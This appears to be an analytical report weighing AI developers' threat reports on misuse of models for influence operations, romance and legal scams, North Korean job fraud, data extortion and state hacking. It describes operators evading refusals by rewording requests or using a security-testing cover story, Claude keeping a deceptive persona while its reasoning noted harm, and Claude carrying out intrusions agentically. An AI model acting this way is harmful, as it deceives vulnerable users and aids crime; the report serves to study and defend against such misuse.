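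The network averaged roughly 127 articles per site, but most of what Anthropic examined drew little observable engagement, and Anthropic saw no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The page for the Democratic Republic of Congo was a partial exception. It was the network's most shared page at the time, although only 318 of the articles, under 4%, dealt with the country. That popularity may have been manufactured, since Anthropic describes the accounts that followed the network in its first weeks as mostly fake personas tied to the country.

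Accounts from local fact-checkers do not show whether real people read the articles. In Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026), Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, says his team had not recognised the full extent of the operation before Anthropic revealed it. That would fit with a network that hardly anyone read. But Watukalusu also describes unreliable electricity and expensive internet access, and another journalist, Joël Kaseso, says most tools for analysing such campaigns cost money, so fact-checkers there could easily miss a campaign that did have readers.

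### A radio station in Bangui

Unlike LKM, the Central African operation had an outlet that people already listened to. Its operator prepared material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui, that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had created and funded in 2017. He worked for Politology, formerly Wagner's influence arm and now controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. He told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to remove the formatting habits that give away AI-generated text. He also offered airtime in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists, to get the material onto the national broadcaster.

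The operator also used Claude to help manage staff. Claude wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", a scoring system for employees' articles, and a procedure for dismissing employees after three strikes. When Claude pointed out that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal seems to have kept the names out of Claude's text, but the operator could have added them by hand.

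Independent evidence supports parts of this account. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), published two months before Anthropic's report, reproduces invoices for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost a little over €20 a month each. The group traced the invoices to Politology's coordinator in the country and found Radio Lengo Songo in Politology's budget documents. After the group shared its findings, OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which were mostly used to translate and summarise press reviews and do open-source research. All Eyes on Wagner points out that none of these tasks would immediately trigger a safeguard.

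Anthropic rates the operation Category Four because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its content daily and local news outlets carried it. The local news coverage is the better reason, because Category Four on Nimmo's scale means that mainstream media have been persuaded or fooled into repeating material planted elsewhere, and the station belonged to the operation from the start. Anthropic rated the MEK operation only Category Two, although the MEK also has its own television and radio outlets. People in Bangui almost certainly heard the station, but Anthropic gives no listener figures and does not say how much of the programming Claude wrote.

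### An election platform for Malaysia

The Malaysian case was mainly a software project. The operator used Claude Code to build dashboards for running about a thousand fake X accounts. The software made each new account behave like a real user during a warm-up period, and regularly changed network addresses to avoid detection. Another part of the platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. A false news site, Malaysia Pulse, rewrote articles from real Malaysian newspapers. It also republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming the sources.

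The operator could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account, but CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) notes that nothing in Anthropic's report connects the operation with the prime minister or his office. Because the platform sells fake views, it would record high numbers even if nobody in Malaysia had seen anything, so the millions of views on the operator's dashboards are even weaker evidence of an audience.

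Claude refused some requests and fulfilled others only in part. It flagged one dossier about an opposition politician as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Anthropic does not say which features the refusals delayed or prevented, but it reports that the operator produced false allegations against named people, so the refusals cannot have stopped the dossiers altogether.

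It is unclear who ordered the work. CNA notes that Anthropic did not identify the customer, connect the platform to a particular election, or say when the operation began or how long it lasted. The platform's seller had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The regulator denied any part in the activities described the day after the report appeared, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic爆黑客滥用AI操纵马国选民影响选举*. In November, the government told parliament that the regulator was still seeking more information from Anthropic, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* (2026).

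Anthropic named the seller as BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* (2026) reports that Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, a Turkish company also known as BBS, denies any connection with the web domain in Anthropic's report beyond a similar name. It may be a different company, in which case its denial does not contradict Anthropic's finding.

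### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 report contains the most detailed public example of what happened after a model refused to help with an influence operation. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's prime minister.

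The user already had a six-part plan to spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration with complaints from fake foreign residents, and stir up discontent over the cost of living. The plan also included accusing her of far-right sympathies, directing anger at American tariffs, and posting favourable descriptions of life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user stopped for a while.

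At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It listed hashtags that the operators had launched, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for this unusual phrase and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October onwards, together with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effects of the tariffs. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that the user edited status reports with ChatGPT, but doesn't say whether the model polished this one.

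The campaign went ahead nearly as planned, within about two weeks of the refusal. It is less clear whether another model replaced ChatGPT. In other documents, the user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask or ban them. Some of the memes on Pixiv were also labeled as AI-generated. But OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the Chinese models, and nothing it published connects them to the plan against Takaichi. The operators may not have needed a model to plan the campaign at all. The user had written most of the plan before asking for help, and one report mentioned 300 operators in the province, who could presumably have finished it themselves.

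Hardly anyone seems to have seen the operation's content. OpenAI found no version of its YouTube video with more than four views, its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and its tweets typically got no reaction. The user said social media companies had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, which may partly explain the small audience.

The user's other reports suggest that low engagement was normal. According to one, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify the numbers, but they are fairly strong evidence because the unit had little reason to understate its own results.

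But the "cyber special operations", as the user called them, did not depend entirely on public attention. They used more than 100 tactics, many against individual dissidents. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, which fits 2023 reporting by Voice of America. They also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another critic so that X would restrict his account, and OpenAI found that the account was restricted. The user reported that some dissidents had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims but took them seriously because of the physical and psychological harassment the user described.

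### Harm without a large audience

The Breakout Scale is poorly suited to this kind of activity because a threatening message to one dissident may have the effect its sender wants while remaining in Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for this reason and proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations with AI and how well fake accounts integrate into communities.

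The MEK case shows why this could matter, because an operation that talks to a few dozen people in Iran through a copy of someone they trust would get a low rating even if all of them believed it. Its operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of their targets. The influence business that Anthropic exposed in 2025 ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging* reports that they interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, although none of the content went viral. The operator wanted long-term contact rather than mass attention. The number of accounts reached doesn't measure how many people answered or changed their views.

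The operation linked to the Emirates aimed at an even smaller audience. Its operator had Claude write testimony that didn't mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its overview of trends, but says in the case study that it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The discrepancy matters because a speech to the council could be more useful to the operator than thousands of tweets.

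### Why most of the posts went unread

Most of the operations wanted a large audience but didn't get one, and a batch of tweets in OpenAI's February report suggests that reach depended partly on how many followers an account already had. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

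Differences in the writing could hardly account for a gap of more than 2,600 to one. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely reason. Six tweets are a very small sample, and view counts can include automated accounts, but the same explanation fits the other cases well. The models made posts easy to write, but the operators' new accounts had almost no readers. LKM could create 250 fake commenters, but they couldn't supply an audience, and social media companies try to remove such accounts.

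Influence operations can reach an existing audience by placing articles in established media. Another Russian operation in the February report had Facebook pages with few followers; the largest had about 3,000, and three new ones had almost none. But African news websites published its articles, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student from St Petersburg. The byline appeared on 53 articles, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four.

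That rating is open to question, though. Nimmo defines the category by traditional media's main form of publication, such as a printed newspaper or a broadcast, so an article that appeared only on a website might not qualify. Getting the articles past an editor is an achievement, but OpenAI gives no readership figures, so it is unclear whether anyone read them.

Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content, but there is little evidence about the reach of Claude's own text. The published material that Anthropic matched to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. RT and Sputnik would have had their audiences without Claude, so the model probably helped by letting one employee produce more.

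Some operations outside the developers' reports appear to have done considerably better. The security company Recorded Future (2025) describes a Russian network called CopyCop whose material regularly gets high organic engagement. CopyCop runs its own uncensored models, based on Meta's Llama 3, so no AI company can refuse its requests or close its account. Much of its success seems to come from pro-Russian influencers who promote the content. If capable operators tend to run their own models, the threat reports will make AI-assisted propaganda look less successful than it is.

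NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* gives an even larger number, 55 million views for five false claims about France. Those views did not necessarily come from 55 million people, or from French voters, and only 1,284 of the 38,877 posts came from accounts based in France. But even without most of those views, the audience could easily be larger than that of all the posts against Takaichi.

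### Did the developers stop the operations early?

Anthropic also attributes the lack of an audience to its own intervention, which in several cases came before the operation could attract followers. The low ratings may therefore be partly a success for its safeguards, but they are very weak evidence of how well the safeguards work if the operations were failing anyway.

Anthropic says that it acted early against LKM, but this is true only in the sense that the network did not yet have an audience. LKM registered its domains in mid-2025, and most of the fake accounts date from June and July. Its sites were publishing coordinated articles on September 11. Anthropic's report covers activity that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network continued for at least eleven weeks after September 11, and possibly almost a year. By the time of the ban, it had published thousands of articles.

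The explanation is more plausible for Malaysia. The operator registered the Malaysia Pulse domain on May 10, 2026, and Anthropic had acted by the end of August. The site's YouTube channel had one video. But Anthropic doesn't date the thousand X accounts, which may be older than the site.

The campaign against Takaichi comes closer to a test, because it went ahead without OpenAI's models after OpenAI refused to help. It still found almost no audience. Social media companies removed many of the accounts, which may partly explain this, but the unit's 50,000 other posts also drew little engagement. Many such operations seem to fail for reasons unrelated to anything an AI developer does.

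Some of these operations may not have failed, however. LKM wrote its articles to climb the search rankings, which can take a long time, so getting little attention in the first year would not prove that the plan couldn't work. A marketing firm can also earn money from a client who looks only at the number of articles. OpenAI similarly says that an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than achieve it.

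Weekly audience figures from before the ban and for some months after it would help to separate these explanations. If LKM's readership had been growing quickly, an early ban would explain much of its limited reach. If the sites continued with another model and still had no readers, the ban would explain hardly any of it. Anthropic publishes neither the figures nor the date of the ban. On the available evidence, ineffectiveness is the better explanation for both LKM and the campaign against Takaichi.

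Early disruption also did not work where an operation already had an audience. The former Sputnik Moldova editor amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's report covers only disruptions from December onwards, so the editor lost access to Claude at least two months after the vote.

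## How have scammers and extortionists used the models?

Audience figures are of little use for judging fraud, because a scam can make a lot of money from fifty people if they are the right ones. An influence operation that reaches so few has failed. The number of people who paid and the amount they lost would be more useful measures of fraud, but the developers rarely know either.

The threat reports describe three kinds of crime for profit. Romance scammers and fake lawyers deceive individuals, North Korean remote workers deceive employers, and extortionists break into organisations, steal data and threaten to publish it. In most of the scams and in the employment fraud, people ran the scheme and used a model to write, translate or program. But one network of dating apps left most of its conversations to Claude, and in the extortion cases Claude carried out much of the break-in.

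### Fake girlfriends and fake lawyers

OpenAI divides a typical scam into the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message or an advert. The zing provokes a strong emotion, such as attraction, greed or panic, and the sting is the demand for money. Scammers worked this way long before AI, and most of those OpenAI caught had added ChatGPT to their existing routine.

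In an operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", scammers who were very likely in Cambodia targeted men in Indonesia. They used ChatGPT to write adverts for a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", and ran them on social media with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The adverts led to an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and then sent him to Telegram. There, automated messages and human scammers using ChatGPT steered him to a fake dating platform. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented one more large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid as much as he could.

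The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their business. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed the accounts, and wrote daily reports that listed each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end of the scam. One user, who gave their occupation as "scammer", asked it for tax advice.

OpenAI's estimates of the damage come mainly from what the scammers typed. OpenAI says at one point that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Elsewhere it says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, and that it could not verify this. The two claims differ because a target may chat with the receptionist and never pay. The scammers' daily reports are probably better evidence than a sales pitch, though workers may exaggerate to please a supervisor.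 The individual sums also need checking. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

"False Witness", another operation that very likely came from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. The scammers set up at least six fake law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had all the money back, then asked for deposits, consultation fees and a 15% "service fee" in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association and bogus confidentiality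 agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere.

The evidence of harm is stronger for this scam than for Date Bait, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had published warnings about it. The FBI said the scam preyed on vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. The scammers suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI mentions no refusals by its models in either case.

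Large scam centres often run several schemes at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, likely in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that combined romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Some users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances. But these details match public reports of criminal groups that lure people to South East Asia with job offers and force them to run scams, so the people typing the messages may also be victims.

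Scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for fairly simple things. In October 2025, OpenAI described an operation that sent text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts discussed their investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had used ChatGPT to translate the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI could follow the scheme from the victim's side because one of its investigators had received one of the texts.

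Fluent translation makes it easier to defraud people in a language the scammer doesn't speak, but the scammer still has to find them. OpenAI thinks that how scammers distribute a scam significantly affects its success, however much AI they use, and that targeted adverts were a major reason people engaged with Date Bait. It admits that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

### GTG-15001: dating apps full of AI personas

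In Date Bait, human scammers joined the conversation once a man had shown interest. GTG-15001, a China-based app studio, had Claude conduct most of its conversations from beginning to end. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or around 500 per persona. If there were close to 25,000 users, the average user received nearly seven messages a day.

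The apps made money differently from the Cambodian scams. Users, typically in the US, had a limited allowance for matching and messaging, and bought coins to refill it. The studio earned more when people kept talking, so it didn't need to invent an emergency or a fee. Anthropic does not say how many of the 25,000 people bought coins or how much they spent, so the number of people deceived is much better documented than the financial harm.

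About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio had recruited as gig workers. They did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls and following users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. They wrote little themselves, because a small model from another company suggested three replies to each message and the worker tapped one. When no real person was available for a video call, the studio's software could play a recording. The software also generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

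Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because the evidence of fraud was outside it. A developer who builds a product on Claude writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. The studio's prompt told Claude to play a persona, never reveal that it was automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and take the conversation through a fixed series of stages. According to Anthropic, it read like the prompt for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Many people knowingly use such apps and usually want the character to stay in role. Users of the studio's apps believed the character was a person because of the advertising. Claude had no access to the advertising or the coins.

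The instruction never to admit to being automated could have been a warning sign, but it wasn't enough to identify a fraud, because the user of an ordinary companion app might ask "are you real?" as part of the story. Anthropic reports that Claude stayed in persona in effectively all of the exchanges the company sampled, but does not say how often users seriously asked whether they were talking to a person.

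In a small number of those exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona. The reasoning is text the model writes to work through a request before it answers, and users would not normally see it. Some of the users in these exchanges had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Anthropic does not explain why. One likely reason is that the model generates one reply at a time, under a system prompt that pushes it to stay in character. The text of a sympathetic reply to someone who is ill looks harmless, and dropping the character in front of a distressed person might seem worse. The harm came from the user's belief that a possible partner had written the reply. Training also determines how the model responds to a problem it has noticed, and the model can recognise harm in its reasoning and still not refuse.

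These exchanges are more worrying for Anthropic than the rest because Claude had noticed that something was wrong and continued. In most of the other conversations, it seems to have lacked the information it needed to recognise the fraud. Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges it sampled, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often this happened. The cases suggest it might help to have a reviewer look at an account when the model's reasoning repeatedly mentions harm, even if its replies look innocent.

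Anthropic compares GTG-15001 with an earlier case from its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), in which a Telegram bot wrote messages for romance scammers. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ", or emotional intelligence. A person still had to find the victim and send the messages. Anthropic says the dating apps were much larger in scale, but its figures don't quite establish this. The bot had over 10,000 monthly users, many of them presumably scammers, while the 25,000 people on the dating apps were being deceived. If each of the bot's users had contacted only a few people, the bot could have reached more victims than the apps.

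The same 2025 report describes services that supplied other fraudsters. One Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to maintain a shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards, and another operator used Claude to build a service selling synthetic identities. Anthropic does not estimate the losses from either.

### How often do people use ChatGPT to check for scams?

While investigating scammers, OpenAI noticed people pasting suspicious messages into ChatGPT to ask whether they were genuine. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people do this "up to three times more often" than scammers use the model to defraud someone. It does not explain how it arrived at this figure.

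OpenAI has also described the comparison in different ways. A few days earlier, in late September, its newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* gave an estimate by Jack Stubbs, one of the company's investigators, that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. OpenAI's recap of a public event reported three times more scam-detection interactions than attempts at misuse. People, interactions and attempts are different units. A scam-centre worker who sends hundreds of messages a day could count as one person, one long attempt or hundreds of interactions. The words "up to" also make the estimate an upper limit, so the true ratio could be much lower.

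The only count of messages is in the newsletter, where scam checks account for around 15 million messages a month worldwide. If the three-to-one ratio of scam checks to scamming applied to messages, scammers would be sending about 5 million a month. GTG-15001 alone generated messages with Claude at roughly that rate. That operation used another company's model and came later, so it doesn't prove OpenAI's estimate wrong. But if OpenAI had overlooked one operation of that size on ChatGPT, the real ratio would have been about one and a half to one.

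OpenAI probably overlooked some misuse, because scammers have good reason to make their requests look like ordinary translation, while people who want to check whether a message is a scam usually say so. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that many people use ChatGPT to check for scams, but not that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. Someone who checks a message may already distrust it and might never have paid, while a single successful scam can cost a victim thousands of dollars. OpenAI says that, for every scam operation in its October report, it saw ChatGPT help people identify the scam correctly. This could mean as little as one correct answer per operation, and OpenAI does not say how often the model mistook a scam for a genuine message. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to use AI to check.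 In a survey of 1,034 American adults that OpenAI cites, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older Americans had.

### North Korean remote workers

The companies that hire North Korean remote workers generally get the programming they pay for, but are deceived about who is doing it. The wages help fund North Korea's weapons programmes in violation of international sanctions. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that these schemes, including those that don't use AI, earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An impostor who gets hired can also misuse their legitimate access to the company's systems.

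The fraud begins with a false identity. Microsoft observed Jasper Sleet, the group mentioned earlier, using AI to identify the skills that job adverts required and tailor an invented candidate to each one. The group used an app called Faceswap to put North Korean workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for CVs, sometimes reusing one portrait for several people. Workers used voice-changing software to disguise their accents during interviews.

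Once hired, the workers relied on Claude every day. Anthropic sorted their activity as follows:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripts | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Back-end development (servers and databases) | 3% |

Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the usage was consistent with someone who already had a job. Such requests rarely look suspicious. To find the accounts, Anthropic started from public reports about the schemes and added information that partners had shared privately, so the decisive evidence came from outside the conversations, as it did with the Central African radio content.

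Anthropic concludes that the workers appeared completely dependent on AI, unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without it. It illustrates this with simulated prompts, including questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley meant. Such questions suggest serious gaps in skill and language. But a model's records contain only the tasks people asked it to help with, so they are likely to make any user seem more dependent than that user really is. Anthropic also expects that each worker can now hold several jobs at once, but doesn't say how many. Its statement that some work at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting.

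Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts associated with fraudulent IT workers. It doesn't say how many of the accounts were with AI services, or how many people and employers were involved. The figure shows that the schemes are large, but not how much AI has enlarged them.

### From 17 organisations to the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

In a case that Anthropic made public in August 2025 and labelled GTG-2002, one criminal used Claude Code to get into organisations, find data worth stealing, and write threats to persuade the victims to pay. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking the files as ransomware normally does.

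The criminal gave Claude a standing instruction file with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude made many of the decisions during the break-ins, including which data to take. It also analysed stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's exact finances and number of employees. For some victims it drew up a "profit plan" with alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals whose details were in it. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

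The cases of September 2026 involve operators whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 and suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victims pay. The operators used their own tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic regarded them as parts of one operation because of their approaches and aims.

| | GTG-2002 (August 2025) | GTG-50014 (September 2026) |
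|---|---|---|
| Operators | One criminal | Several groups of suspected affiliates |
| Victims | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | No total given; companies in several industries and, through them, thousands of their customers |
| Speed | All 17 within about a month | In one case, hours from first access to bulk theft |
| Work done by people | Instructions, cover story, choice to extort | General goals, choice of what to do with the data |
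| Work done by Claude | Break-in, selection of data, ransom amounts and notes | Exploring systems, writing and running programs, extracting data |
| Confirmed payments | None reported | None reported |

In one of the most serious thefts, the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was true.

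The largest victim counts come from attacks on companies that supply software to other businesses. One break-in exposed data from roughly 200 customer organisations, and another exposed data from thousands. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 17 organisations of 2025, which Anthropic appears to have counted as direct targets. Much of the increase reflects the choice of target, since breaking into a supplier can expose its customers' data whether a person or an AI agent does it.

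AI probably made more difference to speed. One affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of collecting login tokens, which let someone into an account without a password, for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another case, the operators went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. However, some criminals moved quickly before they had AI, and Anthropic does not say how long the same people used to take, so we can't tell from its figures how much faster Claude made these attacks.

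The operators typically told Claude what they wanted, such as data from a list of companies, and left Claude to work out how to get it. Claude explored each system, wrote and ran the necessary programs, summarised the results and continued until it had finished. The operators may often not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In 2025, Claude had also helped set the ransoms and write the ransom notes, but Anthropic describes no such role for it in the ShinyHunters cases.

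The suspected affiliates also had other sources of income. One ran an online shop for stolen payment card records at a web address that imitated the French national police. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. They also stole AI access from some victims and used it for further attacks.

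Two other cases involved very different sums. A Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic found a British-based operator who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller earned money whether or not the buyers extorted anyone, and Anthropic reports no victims of the ransomware.

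Payments are hard to confirm because they happen outside the model and victims often have reasons to keep them secret. Anthropic says it worked with authorities and victims to limit the damage from the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. It doesn't name the companies they attacked, so outsiders can't easily compare its account of Claude's role with the victims' own investigations.

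## How have hackers working for states used the models?

Hackers who work for states break into networks in much the same way as extortionists, but they usually want information rather than money and often try to stay unnoticed for months. An intrusion typically goes through five stages:

- Reconnaissance, in which the hacker finds out what computers, software and staff the target has.
- Initial access, usually through a phishing email, a stolen password or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.
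- Persistence, which means making sure the access survives a restart or a changed password.
- Lateral movement from the first computer to others, often with passwords found along the way.
- Exfiltration, in which the hacker picks out the valuable data and copies it.

At any stage of an attack, a model can answer the hacker's questions, write something for the hacker to use, or, in agentic use, carry out the work itself. In 2024, the known state-linked groups used models only to answer questions and write material. By September 2025, according to Anthropic, one such group had Claude carry out most of an attack.

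### From questions to connected tasks

The five groups that Microsoft and OpenAI exposed in February 2024 used the models to do research, translate, draft phishing messages and correct scripts, so a person still had to carry out the attack. Google's January 2025 study dates from the same period, and Google later said that hackers were then using AI just for productivity gains.

In November 2025, Google said this period was over, mainly because of malware that contacts a model while running. Security software often recognises malware by its code, so a program that uses a model to rewrite its own code on each victim's computer would be harder to detect. But Google later described one of the best-known examples, PROMPTFLUX, as experimentation. Another program of this type, HONESTCUE, had no known connection to any attack campaign, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini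 to augment attacks*.

State groups were using the models for more ordinary tasks at the time. Google described a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini in several stages of one campaign, including reconnaissance and research on phishing. In February 2026, Google again reported productivity gains and said it had seen no "paradigm shift" among the advanced groups it tracks, most of which have links to states.

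The table below gives examples from Google's 2026 trackers. Google published *From Prompting to Autonomy* in September, and the examples from that month come from Financial Express, ynet's *גוגל* and Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026).

| Linked to | Group | Use of AI models | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Temp.HEX | Collecting information on individuals in Pakistan | February |
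| China | APT27 | Software to manage relay devices that probably hide where an attack comes from | May |
| China | BASIN CASTLE | Research on targets, troubleshooting during an intrusion | September |
| Iran | APT42 | Research on victims, phishing emails based on their biographies, later also attack tools | February, September |
| North Korea | UNC2970 | Planning attacks on cybersecurity and defence companies | February |
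| North Korea | APT45 | Thousands of prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits | May |
| Russia | UNC5792 | Bots that search Telegram channels for information of interest to the authorities | September |
| Russia | Not named | Filler code that disguises malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations | May |

Most of these uses are help with research, writing and programming. That fits Google's observation in May that hackers, like other users, mostly use models for research and troubleshooting. In a fairly crude example, filler code in one Russian-linked program checked 32 times whether daylight saving time was in effect, apparently to make the program look like a routine administrative tool.

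APT45 is different because it asked Gemini a large number of separate questions about exploits. Google thinks the group could not practically have checked so many flaws without AI, but doesn't describe Gemini attacking anyone.

In another case in the May tracker, a suspected Chinese group used publicly available agent software against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The software stored the information it gathered about the targets, switched between scanning tools on its own, and checked whether the flaws it found were real. Google reports scanning and testing, but no break-in.

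By September, two more Chinese-linked groups were working on automated attack systems. One tried to design its system with Gemini. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets, and saw no activity beyond the attempt to build the system. The other group used a tool that let it send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Each developer would therefore have seen only the requests sent to its own model.

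A third Chinese group, UNC6508, broke into cloud systems at North American research institutions and installed openly available models there. ynet points out that this gave the group free computing power and avoided the monitoring built into commercial services. If many state groups do the same, reports based on commercial accounts will miss much of their AI use.

Hackers can also exploit an AI product without asking its model for help. In November 2026, Google described attacks on cryptocurrency companies by a suspected North Korean group called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The hackers posed as recruiters and tricked their targets into running malicious scripts. They then changed a settings file for Claude Code so that starting the tool also downloaded a backdoor, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports. Claude could not have prevented this by refusing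 a request, because nobody had to ask it to do anything harmful.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The misuse described in Anthropic's November 2025 report went much further than anything Google had described. A group that Anthropic called GTG-1002, and later GTG-10002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It says the victims included major technology corporations and government agencies, but doesn't name them.

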